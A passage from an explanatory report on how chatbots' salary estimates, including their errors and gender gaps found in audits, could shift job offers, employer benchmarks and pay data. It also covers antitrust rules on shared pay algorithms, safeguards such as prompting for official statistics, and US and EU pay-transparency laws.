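| At firms without the tool | 156,865 | 21.1% | 21.9% |

Firms without the tool had no real access date, so the researchers gave each one the date of a similar firm that had it.

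For a job with a median salary of $40,000, the average gap between starting pay and the median would fall from about $7,900 to $6,000. The change appeared in the first quarter after a firm gained access to the benchmark, and only in the jobs it looked up, so a general change in the labor market is an unlikely explanation. The share of starting salaries within 2.5% of the median almost doubled, from 11.6% to 22.1%.

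Firms that would have paid more than the median lowered their offers, and firms that would have paid less raised them. These changes roughly canceled out, so average pay barely changed. One estimate showed a fall of 0.2% and the other a rise of 1.7%, and neither was statistically significant.

The firms chose which jobs to look up. If they chose the ones they were least sure about, the tool would have had a smaller effect on other jobs. But many of the firms must already have had other salary data, so the study measured the effect of adding one more source. An employer with no other information might follow a benchmark more closely.

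### Receptionists and software developers

The benchmark affected pay much more in low-skill jobs than in high-skill jobs. The researchers defined low-skill jobs as those that generally require no more than a high school diploma, and where the average worker is no older than 31 and earns no more than $30,000. Bank tellers, hand packers and receptionists are examples. The high-skill group contains every other job, including software developers.

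| | Low-skill jobs | High-skill jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap before access | 14.5% | 24.0% |
| Average gap after access | 8.7% | 20.5% |
| Reduction in the gap | 40% | 15% |
| Change in average pay | +5.0% to +6.7% | −2.9% to −1.6% (not significant) |

Cullen and colleagues argue that employers see candidates for low-skill jobs as interchangeable, so they find the market rate and offer it to everyone. When hiring a software developer, an employer starts from the median but also considers the person's ability and other offers.

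Average pay rose in low-skill jobs because firms had mostly been paying below the benchmark. The share of new hires who stayed for at least a year also rose, by almost 7 percentage points from about 41%, although only one of the two estimates was statistically significant. Accurate pay information therefore seems to have helped these workers, even though only employers could see it.

A wrong figure could do the most harm in the same jobs, because employers often make take-it-or-leave-it offers for them and some consider it inappropriate for a candidate to ask for more. A software developer who receives a low offer may be able to correct the mistake by negotiating, but a receptionist may have to accept it or look elsewhere.

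### If the benchmark is wrong

Employers also follow figures that don't come from the market. In a separate experiment, Cullen and colleagues asked HR professionals what they would pay for two jobs they expected to fill, then showed each person a hypothetical market median 15% above or below their answer. The professionals moved their offers towards the figure in both cases. But they had no money at stake and no way to check the figure.

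When some large employers abruptly raised pay for a particular job by 10% or more, the benchmark for that job jumped. Firms that looked up the job in the benchmark tool moved their pay to the new benchmark. Firms that hadn't looked it up, or didn't have the tool, adjusted their pay much more slowly.

If a chatbot's figure had the same influence as the payroll benchmark, pay would move toward the wrong number. The 25% reduction in the gap is roughly equivalent to every employer moving its pay a quarter of the way to the benchmark. If the chatbot's figure were 10% too low, an employer that would otherwise have paid the true median would pay about 2.5% less, or about 4% less in low-skill jobs, where the gap fell by 40%. In practice, some employers would copy the figure and others would ignore it. Employers may also trust a chatbot less than payroll records.

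If one employer sets pay too low, workers can partly escape the mistake by finding another that pays more. That becomes harder if many employers rely on the same low figure. The error could also last, because the salaries these employers pay and advertise become the data for later surveys and chatbots.

Employers are probably more likely to notice a benchmark that is too low than one that is too high, because candidates turn down offers and employees leave when pay is too low. A company that pays too much fills its jobs easily and may see no reason to check the benchmark.

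It is unclear whether such errors usually make pay too high or too low. Payscale warns that chatbots inflate job offers because they rely on free public data. But when Cullen and colleagues compared the payroll company's benchmarks with free public ones for popular jobs, they found large differences that didn't consistently go in one direction. Free data may therefore be unreliable without being systematically too high.

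### Unfilled jobs and rejected candidates

A low benchmark can prevent a hire. In the earlier example, a company that matched its job to a more junior level would pay no more than $97,750, and at least half of the people doing the job elsewhere earn more than that. The company might conclude that qualified people are scarce when the problem is its budget.

Some candidates would never reach the offer stage. If the company used two-year-old data, its maximum would be $106,950, and a recruiter who asked applicants what salary they expected might reject someone who wanted $110,000, although the correct range went up to $115,000. Recruiters consider what a candidate is likely to cost, as they did in the salary-disclosure experiment.

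When the employer advertises its pay range, some people will see that the pay is too low and not apply. The employer can't tell how many applicants it has lost this way. A candidate whose chatbot gave too high a figure might also skip a job that pays fairly.

A benchmark that is too high can also reduce hiring, because companies use market pay to plan how many people they can afford. A department with a $1.1 million budget could hire 11 people at $100,000 each. If a chatbot estimated the salary at $110,000, the department would plan for only 10.

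These effects on hiring are plausible, but the benchmarking study couldn't measure them because its payroll records cover only people the firms hired, not rejected candidates or declined offers. Cullen and colleagues note that some firms may have withdrawn a vacancy after seeing the benchmark. No published study appears to have measured how often a chatbot's figure leads an employer to reject someone or leave a job unfilled.

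### What employers say about using AI

Recent evidence on how managers use AI to set pay comes mostly from surveys by companies that sell pay data or software. In Payscale's 2026 survey, about one respondent in five had used AI for benchmarking, and 28% named market pricing and benchmarking as a task they would most like to automate. More named writing job descriptions (46%) or making sure those descriptions reflected the right job level (38%).

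Those two tasks can change pay even if no one asks the chatbot for a salary figure. Suppose a chatbot drafts a receptionist's job description and includes managing the office budget as a duty. Whoever matches the job to a survey might then choose "office manager" and set a higher salary. An employer that checked only the pay figure would miss this mistake.

In Payscale's 2025 survey, 38% of employers agreed that AI tools led to higher salary demands, according to DeRose. This figure reflects employers' opinions rather than a measurement of what candidates and employees asked for. Ron Seifert of Korn Ferry advised managers to expect inflated requests, explain how the company sets pay and find out whether the employee has another offer. Seifert doubted that a conversation with an employee would change an employer's pay practices.

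None of these results shows how many managers have followed a chatbot's figure when deciding an offer or a raise. *From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes algorithms that already set workers' pay in app-based work. A manager who consults a chatbot, by contrast, still has to decide whether to use its answer.

### When competing employers use the same source

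US competition law forbids employers that compete for workers from agreeing on what to pay them. The Supreme Court condemned such an agreement among shipowners in 1926. According to *Antitrust and Worker Welfare* (Hovenkamp, 2026), more recent decisions have applied the same rule to exchanges of salary information intended to suppress wages. Salary surveys are hard to judge under this rule because competitors supply the data and then use the results to set pay.

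For years, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) offered employers a "safety zone". The agencies would not challenge a survey if a third party ran it and the data were anonymous, sufficiently aggregated and more than three months old. Both agencies withdrew the safety zone in 2023, partly because they thought it allowed too much information sharing.

In their current guidance, *Antitrust Guidelines for Business Activities Affecting Workers* (2025), the DOJ and FTC warn that sharing sensitive pay information through a third party's product or an algorithm may be illegal, even if employers are free to ignore the resulting recommendations. Competing employers may also commit a crime by agreeing on a benchmark or a starting point for pay, even if they don't agree on a specific wage.

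The guidelines explain how the agencies interpret the law but don't have the force of law. The FTC approved them by three votes to two, four days before the change of administration in January 2025, and its incoming chair dissented, as the law firm Crowell reported in *DOJ and FTC Issue New Antitrust Guidelines* (2025). In 2026 the agencies asked for comments on broader guidance about collaboration between competitors, which could include algorithmic pricing, data sharing and labor. They were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

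A proposed settlement from May 2026 gives some idea of what the government objects to. The Justice Department had accused Agri Stats, a data company, of helping meat processors raise prices by sharing detailed information among them. Under the settlement, Agri Stats would have to stop reporting labor and other data for individual companies or facilities. The information would also have to be at least 45 days old on average, and most of it would have to be available for the public to buy (Federal Register, *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc*, 2026).

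The Agri Stats case was mainly about meat prices, but its reasoning could matter for pay surveys. The government argued that the data sharing itself harmed competition. It rarely does this, according to WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026), and usually treats shared data as evidence of a secret agreement. An earlier settlement dealt directly with wages, after the government accused poultry processors and a consulting firm of exchanging information about plant workers' current and future pay.

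A general chatbot that answers from public web pages is different because employers haven't given it confidential data to pass on to competitors. Courts have held that companies may independently choose the same algorithm and set their own prices, according to Today's General Counsel's *Decoding Algorithmic Price Fixing*, but agreeing to follow the algorithm's output would probably be illegal. By the same reasoning, two hospitals could separately ask ChatGPT what nurses earn and both offer that salary. If their managers agreed beforehand to use ChatGPT's answer, they would probably be fixing wages, even if the answer was accurate.

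The risk increases if employers enter their own pay scales or planned raises. Steptoe's *Antitrust and AI Agreements Beyond Price Fixing* warns that an AI model could become a "hub" that reveals competitors' confidential information through its answers. MLex (2026) reported that an assistant attorney general for the District of Columbia made a similar point about pricing in March. This could happen with pay only if one employer's information influenced the answers another receives, which is more likely with a tool built for a particular industry than with separate ChatGPT conversations.

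California has gone further than the federal government by passing AB 325, a law on shared pricing algorithms. According to the law firm Pillsbury, it covers "any methodology" that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data to influence a price, including employees' pay. Another firm, Wilson Sonsini, notes that the law doesn't define competitors' data, so public data might count. The law could therefore cover a chatbot that bases its salary estimates on other employers' job advertisements.

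Using such an algorithm breaks the California law only if employers use it as part of a conspiracy or someone coerces others into adopting its recommendations. Lawmakers dropped an earlier proposal to ban algorithms that use competitors' non-public data, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard, Creates Uncertainty on Coercive Uses* (2025).

No US agency or court appears to have applied these rules to a general chatbot's salary estimates. Similar pay at several employers would not prove that they had colluded. Cullen and colleagues built a mathematical model of a competitive labor market in which each firm has to guess what the others will pay. Offering more raises a firm's costs but makes it more likely to fill the job. In the model, when firms learn the true market rate, their offers converge without any agreement, and average pay rises because firms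 that would have offered too little have to compete harder.

That result depends on the benchmark being accurate. If a chatbot's figure were too low and many employers independently followed it, workers could earn less without anyone having broken the law.

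## How large could the effect on pay and hiring be?

If a chatbot overestimated the pay for a $130,000 job by 7.5% and the candidate added the whole error to their request, the offer might rise by about $5,000. The average increase across all new hires, most of whom never negotiate, would probably be a few hundred dollars. These figures are illustrative because they combine errors measured on models with recruiters' behavior in experiments that didn't involve chatbots.

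### One candidate and one wrong number

A simple way to estimate the effect is to multiply four numbers:

change in offer = true pay × signed error × share of the error that reaches the ask × pass-through from ask to offer

In the experiment where recruiters judged counteroffers, each extra dollar requested raised the recommended salary by about 52 cents, which can serve as the pass-through. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* found that models overestimated pay for AI jobs by roughly 7.5% more than for other jobs. That figure can serve as the error, although the study's salary benchmark is doubtful.

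On a $130,000 job, a 7.5% error is $9,750. If the candidate adds all of it to their ask, the offer rises by $9,750 × 0.52, or about $5,070. If the candidate moves only halfway towards the chatbot's figure, as German employees did when they saw what similar workers earned, the offer rises by about $2,535.

Other studies give a higher pass-through:

| Evidence | Pass-through | Change in the offer |
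|---|---|---|
| Recruiters judging counteroffers | 0.52 | $5,070 |
| Recruiters told an applicant's current salary | 0.68 | $6,630 |
| Final salaries on Hired.com | 0.71 | $6,920 |
| Employers' bids for the same job on Hired.com | 0.77 | $7,550 |
| Bids after Hired.com changed its form | 0.91 | $8,870 |

Roussille's figures for final salaries and for bids on the same job come from comparing candidates with similar résumés. People who ask for more may be better in ways a résumé doesn't capture, so these comparisons may overstate how much asking for more raises bids and salaries. This is a smaller problem for bids, because companies made them before meeting the candidates. Evidence from the form change largely avoids the problem, but the change raised women's asks by only about 3%, less than half the increase in this example.

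The recruiters who judged counteroffers also granted a larger share of small requests than of large ones. A constant rate of 52 cents per dollar may therefore be too low for someone who would otherwise have asked for exactly $130,000, and too high for someone who was already asking for far more.

Results from real negotiations suggest some caution about the larger figures. Cullen and colleagues found that 48.2% of the technology workers who negotiated got a better offer, and that those offers rose by 13.9% on average. That implies an average gain of 6.7% for everyone who negotiated. The researchers' own rough estimate is lower, at $7,377 a year, or about 3.4% of the average offer. On a $130,000 job, those percentages would be about $8,700 and $4,400. A chatbot's error would have to add $5,070 to what the candidate would have gained anyway, which seems a lot.

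### When asking for more doesn't pay

The higher salary requests in the recruiter experiment also raised the rejection rate by 4.6 percentage points, after adjusting for differences between résumés. If the added risk is proportional to the extra pay requested, asking for $9,750 more would add 1.6 points, or 16 more rejections per 1,000 candidates.

Whether the higher ask is worth the risk depends on what a rejection costs the candidate and whether the employer can pay more. The table gives the expected change in first-year pay, starting from the experiment's 7.7% rejection rate:

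| Cost of a rejection | If the offer rises by $5,070 | If the offer can't rise | Pass-through needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| $13,000 (another job at 10% less pay) | +$4,400 | −$200 | 0.02 |
| $65,000 (six months without pay) | +$3,600 | −$1,000 | 0.12 |
| $130,000 (a year without pay) | +$2,500 | −$2,100 | 0.24 |

On these assumptions, the average candidate gains from the chatbot's mistake if the employer has room to pay more. A candidate who would be out of work for a year after a rejection would lose on average if asking for more raised the risk of rejection by more than about 3.5 percentage points, roughly twice the estimated increase.

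The recruiters had no money at stake, so real employers could be less forgiving. But only 1.9% of the technology workers who answered an optional question about backlash from negotiating said they had already experienced it. Neither the recruiter figure nor the 1.9% is a good measure of the risk of asking for too much because of a chatbot.

If a fixed pay band or a collective agreement sets the salary, the pass-through may be zero, and the candidate takes a risk with no gain. But Chotiputsilp and colleagues cite research in which individual bargaining was common even under formal pay structures. A candidate who can't change the pay scale may still be able to argue for a higher place on it.

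### An underestimate over ten years

The same calculation works for a figure that is too low. In the audit by Born and colleagues, models recommended lower target salaries for women than for equally qualified men. The audit can't show what the correct target was, but suppose it was the one given to men.

A woman who followed the advice of Claude, the model with the largest gap, would ask for $15,915 less and receive an offer about $8,280 lower. Her risk of rejection would also fall by about 2.6 percentage points. Even if a rejection cost her a year's pay, the lower risk would be worth only about $3,400.

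Born and colleagues point out that small differences in starting pay can compound through percentage raises, but they don't measure the effect. With raises of 3% a year, a rate chosen only for illustration, the differences would be:

| Source of the gap | Starting difference | Difference in year 10 | Total over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | $830 | $1,080 | $9,500 |
| Average of the four models | $3,030 | $3,950 | $34,700 |
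| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $8,280 | $10,800 | $94,900 |

Most of each total is the starting difference repeated over ten years. Compounding accounts for only about $12,100 of the $94,900. Equal percentage raises also leave the relative gap unchanged. If the man started at $130,000, the woman would earn 6.4% less than him in both the first year and the tenth.

Changing jobs could shrink the difference. Suppose the woman in the Claude example moves after five years and tells her new employer what she earns. If the employer reacted like the recruiters in the salary-disclosure experiment by Agan and colleagues, about 68% of the difference would remain, and it would add up to about $78,600 over ten years. If the new employer didn't know her past pay and offered both people the same salary, the total would stop growing at about $43,900.

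Some evidence suggests that past pay differences carry over into new offers when employers know what candidates earned before. *On the Basis of Leverage*, a study of more than 700,000 initial salary offers to US candidates between 2017 and 2020, found that gender gaps narrowed when employers no longer knew candidates' past salaries.

### From one candidate to all new hires

Most new hires don't negotiate (only 30.4% of those in ZipRecruiter's survey had), so the average effect is much smaller than the effect on one person who does. If every candidate had used a chatbot with a 7.5% error, and those who negotiated had added the full error to the salary they asked for, the average offer for a $130,000 job would have risen by about $1,540.

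If the share of candidates who use chatbots for salary estimates is between Payscale's 18% and the Harris Poll's one in three, the average increase across all candidates would be between $280 and $510, or 0.2% to 0.4% of pay. It would be higher if chatbot users are more likely than other candidates to negotiate.

An employer's mistake can affect even people who never negotiate. If employers moved their offers a quarter of the way towards a chatbot's figure, as firms did with the payroll company's benchmarks, a 7.5% overestimate would raise each offer by about $2,440. Roughly a fifth of Payscale's respondents had used AI for benchmarking. If a fifth of hiring involved a chatbot in this way, the average increase across all hires would be just under $500, about the same as the higher estimate for candidates.

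### One shared error

Mistakes about pay can cancel out across a market when people make them independently, but not when everyone gets the same mistake from one model. Suppose 1,000 candidates guess what a job pays, and their errors are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of 10%. Their average guess would typically be within about 0.3% of the true figure. If they all instead use a model's estimate that is 7.5% too high, their average will be 7.5% too high, however many people ask.

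A shared error is also harder for an employer to notice. An employer can easily spot one candidate who asks for too much, but may conclude that market pay has risen if every candidate does. If the recruiter then consults the same chatbot, the request will look normal, and most of the error could end up in the offer.

The effect on hiring also depends on how many candidates ask for too much. If one does, the employer can choose someone else, so the rejection usually changes who gets the job, not whether it is filled. If every candidate does, the employer has to pay more, wait or leave the job unfilled. The estimate of 16 extra rejections per 1,000 candidates therefore can't be used to predict how many jobs a market would lose.

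Chatbots appear to share some of their errors. In both the AI job-title study and the audit by Born and colleagues, every model had a gap in the same direction. But the size of the gap varied widely, and even successive versions of ChatGPT can give very different figures for the same job. People who use different models would therefore pass on some errors that the models share and others that are specific to one model.

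Many workers can also make the same mistake without a chatbot. German workers at low-paying firms tended to underestimate what other employers would pay, so a chatbot with a small error could still give them a better estimate.

### How employers might adapt

If employers accept higher requests, pay will move towards the chatbots' figures. But granting one request can make it harder to refuse the next. When Chotiputsilp and colleagues asked recruiters why they might be reluctant to negotiate, 66% cited the risk of wider renegotiations and higher salaries for future candidates, and 65% cited fairness to other candidates. Estimates based on individual requests may therefore overstate how much a higher request raises pay when everyone asks for more.

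Employers could also learn to discount requests. Recruiters in the salary-disclosure experiment gave about a third less weight to the part of men's pay that came from the gender gap than to other differences in pay. If employers discounted chatbot-inflated requests by the same proportion, the $5,070 increase would fall to about $3,330.

The fall could be much larger if employers stopped treating a high request as a sign of other offers. In the recruiter experiment, the higher requests raised recruiters' estimates of the candidate's best other offer by $13,249. In the researchers' model, each dollar added to that estimate raises the recommended salary by 91 cents, so this inference accounts for about $12,060 of the $14,567 increase in recommended salaries. Without it, each extra dollar requested would raise the offer by about 9 cents, and the chatbot's error would raise it by only about $870.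 More of the effect would remain if some of it came from anchoring on the request rather than from this inference.

Discounting salary requests would hurt candidates whose figures were accurate. An employer that expects everyone to ask for 7.5% too much may assume that a candidate who reasonably asks for $130,000 would accept about $121,000.

### If everyone negotiated

Better information could narrow unfair pay gaps, as it did on Hired.com. Cullen and colleagues built a mathematical model of what would happen if every worker were encouraged to negotiate. Their experiment encouraged too few people to change how employers set pay, but a market-wide campaign might.

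In the model, the employer and the worker both know the most the employer would pay. The employer makes an offer at or below that maximum. The worker can accept it or ask for more, but doesn't know whether the employer is open to negotiation. If the worker asks for more, an employer that isn't open to negotiation withdraws the offer. One that is open agrees to any amount up to its maximum and withdraws the offer if the worker asks for more than that.

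The best request is therefore exactly the employer's maximum, and it is worth making if:

chance the employer is open × maximum + chance it is not × fallback pay > original offer

Suppose the offer is $120,000, the maximum is $130,000 and the worker thinks there is an 80% chance that the employer is open to negotiation. The worker should negotiate if their fallback, such as an offer from another company, is worth more than $80,000.

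If every employer is open to negotiation and every worker knows it, a low first offer gains the employer nothing, because the worker will ask for the most the employer would pay and get it. Employers therefore offer that amount immediately, and no one needs to negotiate. Workers take the jobs in which they are worth most, and people with the same value and job offers earn the same, even if some have worse fallbacks. The researchers call this a "lean-in" equilibrium. It makes the most difference where employers face little competition for workers, since competing employers already bid pay up.

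Chatbots that encourage everyone to negotiate could move a market in this direction. But the model assumes that workers know each employer's maximum, and a wrong salary estimate could mislead them about it. If a chatbot persuades the worker in the example to ask for $139,750, the employer will withdraw the offer. If the worker asks for $125,000 instead, an employer that is open to negotiation will agree, and the worker will unknowingly lose $5,000 a year.

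The recruiters in the experiment were much more forgiving than the employers in this model. The researchers report similar results when a failed negotiation sometimes leaves the original offer in place. Still, the example suggests that candidates would discover overestimates sooner than underestimates, because they notice when an employer turns them down but not when it would have paid more.

The model is less useful for predicting how many people employers would hire. The number of employers is fixed in the model, and in the lean-in equilibrium they gain nothing from filling a job. Real employers might respond by creating fewer jobs.

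### Wrong figures in later data

A chatbot's error could also end up in the data that later chatbots use. An employer might publish a pay range based on a chatbot's estimate, and the new hire might report the salary on a website. Future models could learn from both, and a chatbot that searches the web could find them much sooner.

Suppose a chatbot always gives a figure 7.5% above the pay in its sources, and employers move pay part of the way from its original level towards that figure. If the new salaries then become the chatbot's sources, and the process repeats, pay would rise as follows:

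| How far employers move towards the chatbot's figure | Rise after one round | Eventual rise |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 25% | 1.9% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 3.8% | 8.1% |

The repetition adds little unless employers follow the chatbot closely. But it could be hard to detect, because official statistics would record the higher salaries as real pay. In the 25% example, the chatbot's figure would eventually be about 10% above the job's original pay, but its error measured against the latest official data would still be 7.5%.

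Hired.com created a small loop of this kind, because past bids determined the figure on its form and that figure influenced new bids. The bids women received rose by 2.6%, but women were about a fifth of the site's candidates, so the average bid would have risen by about 0.5%.

Researchers could look for a larger feedback loop by comparing advertised pay with payroll records in occupations where chatbots' estimates are consistently too high or too low. If advertised pay moved towards the chatbots' figures before actual pay did, the error would be entering public data through job ads first. OEWS would be less vulnerable at that stage because it is based on the wages employers report paying, not the wages they advertise.

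## What makes a chatbot's salary figure safer to use?

The best-supported safeguard is having the chatbot look up an official figure instead of recalling one. OpenAI tested this for national averages, and the answers were almost always right. Most other precautions are reasonable responses to known errors, but no published study appears to have tested whether they improve estimates or pay. More employers must now disclose a pay range, which gives both sides a figure that didn't come from the candidate's chatbot.

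### A better prompt

Instead of "How much do nurses make?", a nurse in Chicago could ask:

> Look up the annual pay of registered nurses in the Chicago-Naperville-Elgin area in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics. Give me the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles, the month and year they describe, the official occupation title and a link to the table. If you can't find the table, tell me and don't estimate. Don't suggest what I should ask for.

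| Part of the prompt | Error it addresses | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Official source | A figure recalled from training or taken from a poor website | Tested for national averages |
| Local area | A national average that is far too high or low for the area | Untested |
| Month and year | An outdated figure | Partly tested, since OpenAI's prompt specified the year |
| Percentiles | Confusing the mean with the median, or hiding how much pay varies | Untested |
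| Occupation title | Matching the job to the wrong official category | Untested |
| Permission not to answer | A guess that looks like an official figure | Untested |
| No negotiating advice | Mixing up what a job pays with what to ask for | Untested |

OpenAI tested the source and year only together. The link is probably the most useful part, because the user can open the table and check the number. In that case, the chatbot mainly saves the user the trouble of finding the right table.

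A safer prompt leaves out the user's name, gender and current salary, and whether the user is a candidate or an employer. In audits, each of these details changed the pay that chatbots recommended. It is also safer to turn off the chatbot's memory, which may contain some of these details.

Removing a name is harder when the user wants advice about a real person, perhaps with a résumé attached. Salinas and colleagues tested another solution, which is to include a market value in the prompt. They asked GPT-4 what to offer for a bicycle, a car or a house, and compared its answers when only the seller's name changed. With no other details, its offers for bicycles and cars were much lower when the seller had a name common among Black Americans. Adding a description reduced these gaps but often didn't eliminate them, and describing the house created a racial gap. When the prompt included a market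 value, such as the car's Kelley Blue Book price, the offers were nearly identical for every group.

The closest equivalent for a job is an official pay figure. Someone who wants negotiating advice could look up that figure and include it in a second prompt. This is an inference from the results for cars and houses, because the study's salary prompts used the candidate's previous pay instead. The quality of the advice would also depend on the quality of the figure.

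### Checks before a negotiation

A user can ask what a job pays in two separate chats, once as the candidate and once as the hiring manager, and the answers should match. Asking in both roles what salary to open with will probably produce different answers, and the manager's version gives the candidate some idea of how low the employer might start.

This check can't detect an error that affects both answers. When a new version of ChatGPT recommends much higher pay to both sides, as GPT-4o did, averaging the two answers doesn't remove the increase.

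Candidates can also decide the lowest salary they would accept before they see an offer. No one appears to have tested whether this protects against a chatbot's mistakes, but in negotiation experiments, people who focused on their own target or the other side's limits were less influenced by the first offer.

A candidate's reservation wage, the lowest pay they would accept, should depend more on their savings and alternatives than on a chatbot's estimate, because a mistake could last a long time. Krueger and Mueller, whose research OpenAI cites, found that unemployed workers lowered their reservation wages by only 0.05% to 0.14% a week. Even at the faster rate, someone who had raised their minimum by 7.5% because of a chatbot would reverse less than half of the increase in six months.

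### What developers could change

OpenAI required ChatGPT to give a year and a source with every wage in its accuracy test. But four sample answers in the same report give a pay benchmark without a year or source. One invented user asks what salary range to expect as an assistant store manager and gets a single figure. The answers warn that pay depends on things such as shifts and experience, but a user couldn't check the numbers or tell how old they were. Adding the source and date would be easy and have no obvious drawback.

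Ranges need more care because, on Hired.com, women who saw a salary range asked for less than comparable men. A form that started with the median closed the gap. A chatbot could therefore give the median first, then the percentiles, and explain which jobs tend to pay near the top or bottom. Official tables don't contain that explanation, so the developer would need another source.

Developers could also separate the salary estimate from the negotiating advice. For example, a chatbot might report a median of $100,000 and then suggest opening at $108,000 to leave room to negotiate. The user could reject the tactic and keep the estimate. Developers could check that candidates and employers get the same estimate, even if the advice differs.

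An audit like the one Salinas and colleagues ran could find salary gaps by identity. They ran each combination of 42 prompts and 40 names 100 times, for 168,000 answers. They consider such an audit cheap enough to run routinely before a model's release, though not a complete test for bias. They also recommend audits when a company builds a model into its own product.

The researchers asked for numbers because a yes-or-no question, such as whether to hire someone, may be too crude to reveal a difference. But an audit like this can't show which sectors' estimates are too high. To find that out, developers would have to compare the answers with official pay data for each occupation.

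Companies may have little legal reason to run such tests. Salinas and colleagues write that it isn't clear whether these gaps are illegal, partly because intent is hard to define for an algorithm.

### What employers should record

An employer with a documented pay range is less likely to change an offer because of one chatbot answer. But the range is only as accurate as the benchmark behind it. The employer should record each benchmark's source, date, location, matched job and percentile. If a figure turns out to be wrong, the employer can then find every pay range that depends on it. Listing only "ChatGPT" as the source is much less useful, because a later version may give a different answer to the same question.

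This is ordinary good practice, and no study appears to have measured whether it reduces pay errors. Some laws give employers another reason to do it. Since January 2026, the pay scale in a California job posting has had to be a "good faith estimate", according to SixFifty's *Latest pay transparency legal updates*. An employer could defend its estimate more easily with a saved survey result than with a chatbot answer that no one kept. Maine requires employers to keep each employee's job and pay history for three years after the person leaves, according to Foley & Lardner's *3 New Pay Transparency State Laws Raise Compliance Risks* (2026), but that history wouldn't show where a benchmark came from.

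### Pay-transparency laws in the United States

Federal law doesn't require employers to put pay in job advertisements, but many states do. Loio's *Pay Transparency Laws by State* (2026) listed 14 such states in July, plus the District of Columbia. Clockspot's *Pay Transparency Laws by State* listed 16 in May, including some whose laws had passed but not taken effect. Colorado's law dates from 2021, and ABA Journal's *State laws about pay transparency in job ads are gaining popularity* describes it as a trendsetter.

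Virginia's pay disclosure law took effect on July 1, 2026. It covers public and internal job postings and applies to companies of any size, according to Cooley's *Show Me the Money (or the Wage Range)* (2026). Maine's law followed on July 29, and Connecticut was due to start requiring disclosure in job advertisements in October, rather than only on request. Delaware's law takes effect in September 2027.

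Applicants elsewhere may have to ask for the pay range. Rhode Island employers must give it on request and before discussing pay, according to the law firm Jackson Lewis. Ohio has no statewide rule, but Cincinnati, Cleveland, Columbus and Toledo have their own.

Penalties also vary, from $100 per violation in some states to as much as $250,000 in New York City. Washington lets applicants sue, and Clockspot reports more than 300 proposed class actions there since June 2024.

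### The EU Pay Transparency Directive

The EU directive requires employers to tell applicants the starting pay or pay range early enough for an informed negotiation. It also bans questions about past pay, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains. The directive doesn't require the figure to be in the advertisement, although some countries do.

Member states had until June 7, 2026, to write the directive into national law. Only Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovakia met the deadline, according to National Law Review's *EU Pay Transparency* (2026). Deloitte's *EU Pay Transparency Directive Legal Tracker* (2026), updated on November 20, adds Greece, where the main duties began on November 1, and Spain, where a decree took effect on November 19. That makes six of the 27 countries. Finland's parliament approved its laws on November 11, but they were not yet in force.

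Poland and Estonia have adopted the rules on telling applicants about pay but not the full EU pay transparency directive. A French bill would ban job advertisements without a pay range. Germany has published no bill, so employers there have no legal duty to disclose pay before hiring someone. Sweden's government has said it doesn't intend to introduce its draft and wants to renegotiate the directive. Davies (2026) reported in *Gender Pay Transparency Directive* that the European Commission said again in July that it expects full compliance.

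### How many job advertisements state pay

The job site Indeed tracks the share of its postings that include pay. The June figures below come from Canadian HR Reporter's *How many Canadian job ads include salary info for HR jobs?* and the March figures from Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the site's research arm:

| Country | Postings that state pay | Month in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 97% | June |
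| United Kingdom | 58% | June |
| Canada | 57% | June |
| United States | 49% | June |
| Netherlands | 48% | March |
| France | 43% | March |
| Ireland | 39% | March |
| Italy | 36% | March |
| Spain | 17% | March |
| Germany | 12% | March |

About half of American postings therefore still list no pay that a candidate could compare with a chatbot's estimate. The job site Indeed put the share of US postings that do list pay at 57.8% in September 2024, so the share may have fallen since then, or the two figures may use different methods. In most of the European countries, the share had leveled off or declined slightly before the directive's deadline.

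Disclosure laws can raise this share quickly. In Ontario, it rose by about 30 percentage points in a year, and Indeed Hiring Lab attributes Canada's recent progress to laws there and in British Columbia. Later figures for Italy, where advertisements must now include a pay range, could show whether the EU rules have a similar effect.

Voluntary disclosure may grow too. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy WTW, 79% of US companies were sharing pay ranges with outside candidates, or were planning or considering it, according to HR Dive.

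### When recruiters know the range is public

The experiment with 493 recruiters also tested the effect of posting a pay range. Chotiputsilp and colleagues told about half of the recruiters that the company had posted its range in the job advertisement to comply with local pay-transparency laws, and told the others that it had not.

Posting the range had no statistically significant effect on recommended salaries, or on how much a high request raised them. It did change who benefited when recruiters recommended people for senior positions:

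| Change in the chance of a senior recommendation after a high request | Range not posted | Range posted |
|---|---|---|
| Men | +15.7 points | +8.7 points |
| Women | +4.7 points | +6.8 points |
| Gap between men and women | 11.0 points | 1.9 points |

The gap narrowed mostly because men gained less from asking for more, while women's gain rose only slightly. The estimated 9.1-point reduction is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 18 points. Posting the range did not noticeably change the gender difference in how much a high request raised the risk of rejection.

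Chotiputsilp and colleagues' model suggests that even when the range was posted, recruiters took a high request as a better sign of skill in men than in women. But the gender difference that those beliefs didn't explain fell from about 6 points to roughly zero. The researchers conclude that posting the range limited recruiters' discretion.

Only the recruiters in the posted-range group read the reminder about the law, so it may have mattered as much as the posting itself. These recruiters were 6.6 points more likely to mention legal concerns about making exceptions, although this difference was significant only at the 10% level. An experiment in which both groups read the reminder could separate the two effects.

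### A posted range is also an anchor

This experiment used fictitious candidates whose salary requests were set by the researchers, so it can't show how a posted range changes what real people ask for. Suppose a chatbot tells a candidate that a job pays $100,000, but the advertisement gives a range of $115,000 to $155,000. The candidate will probably ask for more, correcting the chatbot's mistake. But someone who could have got $150,000 might settle for $125,000 because it looks comfortably within the range.

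Wide ranges make this more likely because candidates have to guess where they fall within them. Posted ranges in Canada have been widening. In the first half of 2026, the typical spread was 18% (for example, from $100,000 to $118,000), according to Canadian HR Reporter. Employers that had been reluctant to disclose pay before the new rules tended to post less precise ranges.

A range also doesn't show whether the employer will negotiate. In Leibbrandt and List's experiment, stating in a job ad that pay was negotiable reduced the gender gap in applications by about 45%, according to OpenAI. Employers could add the same statement to a posted range.

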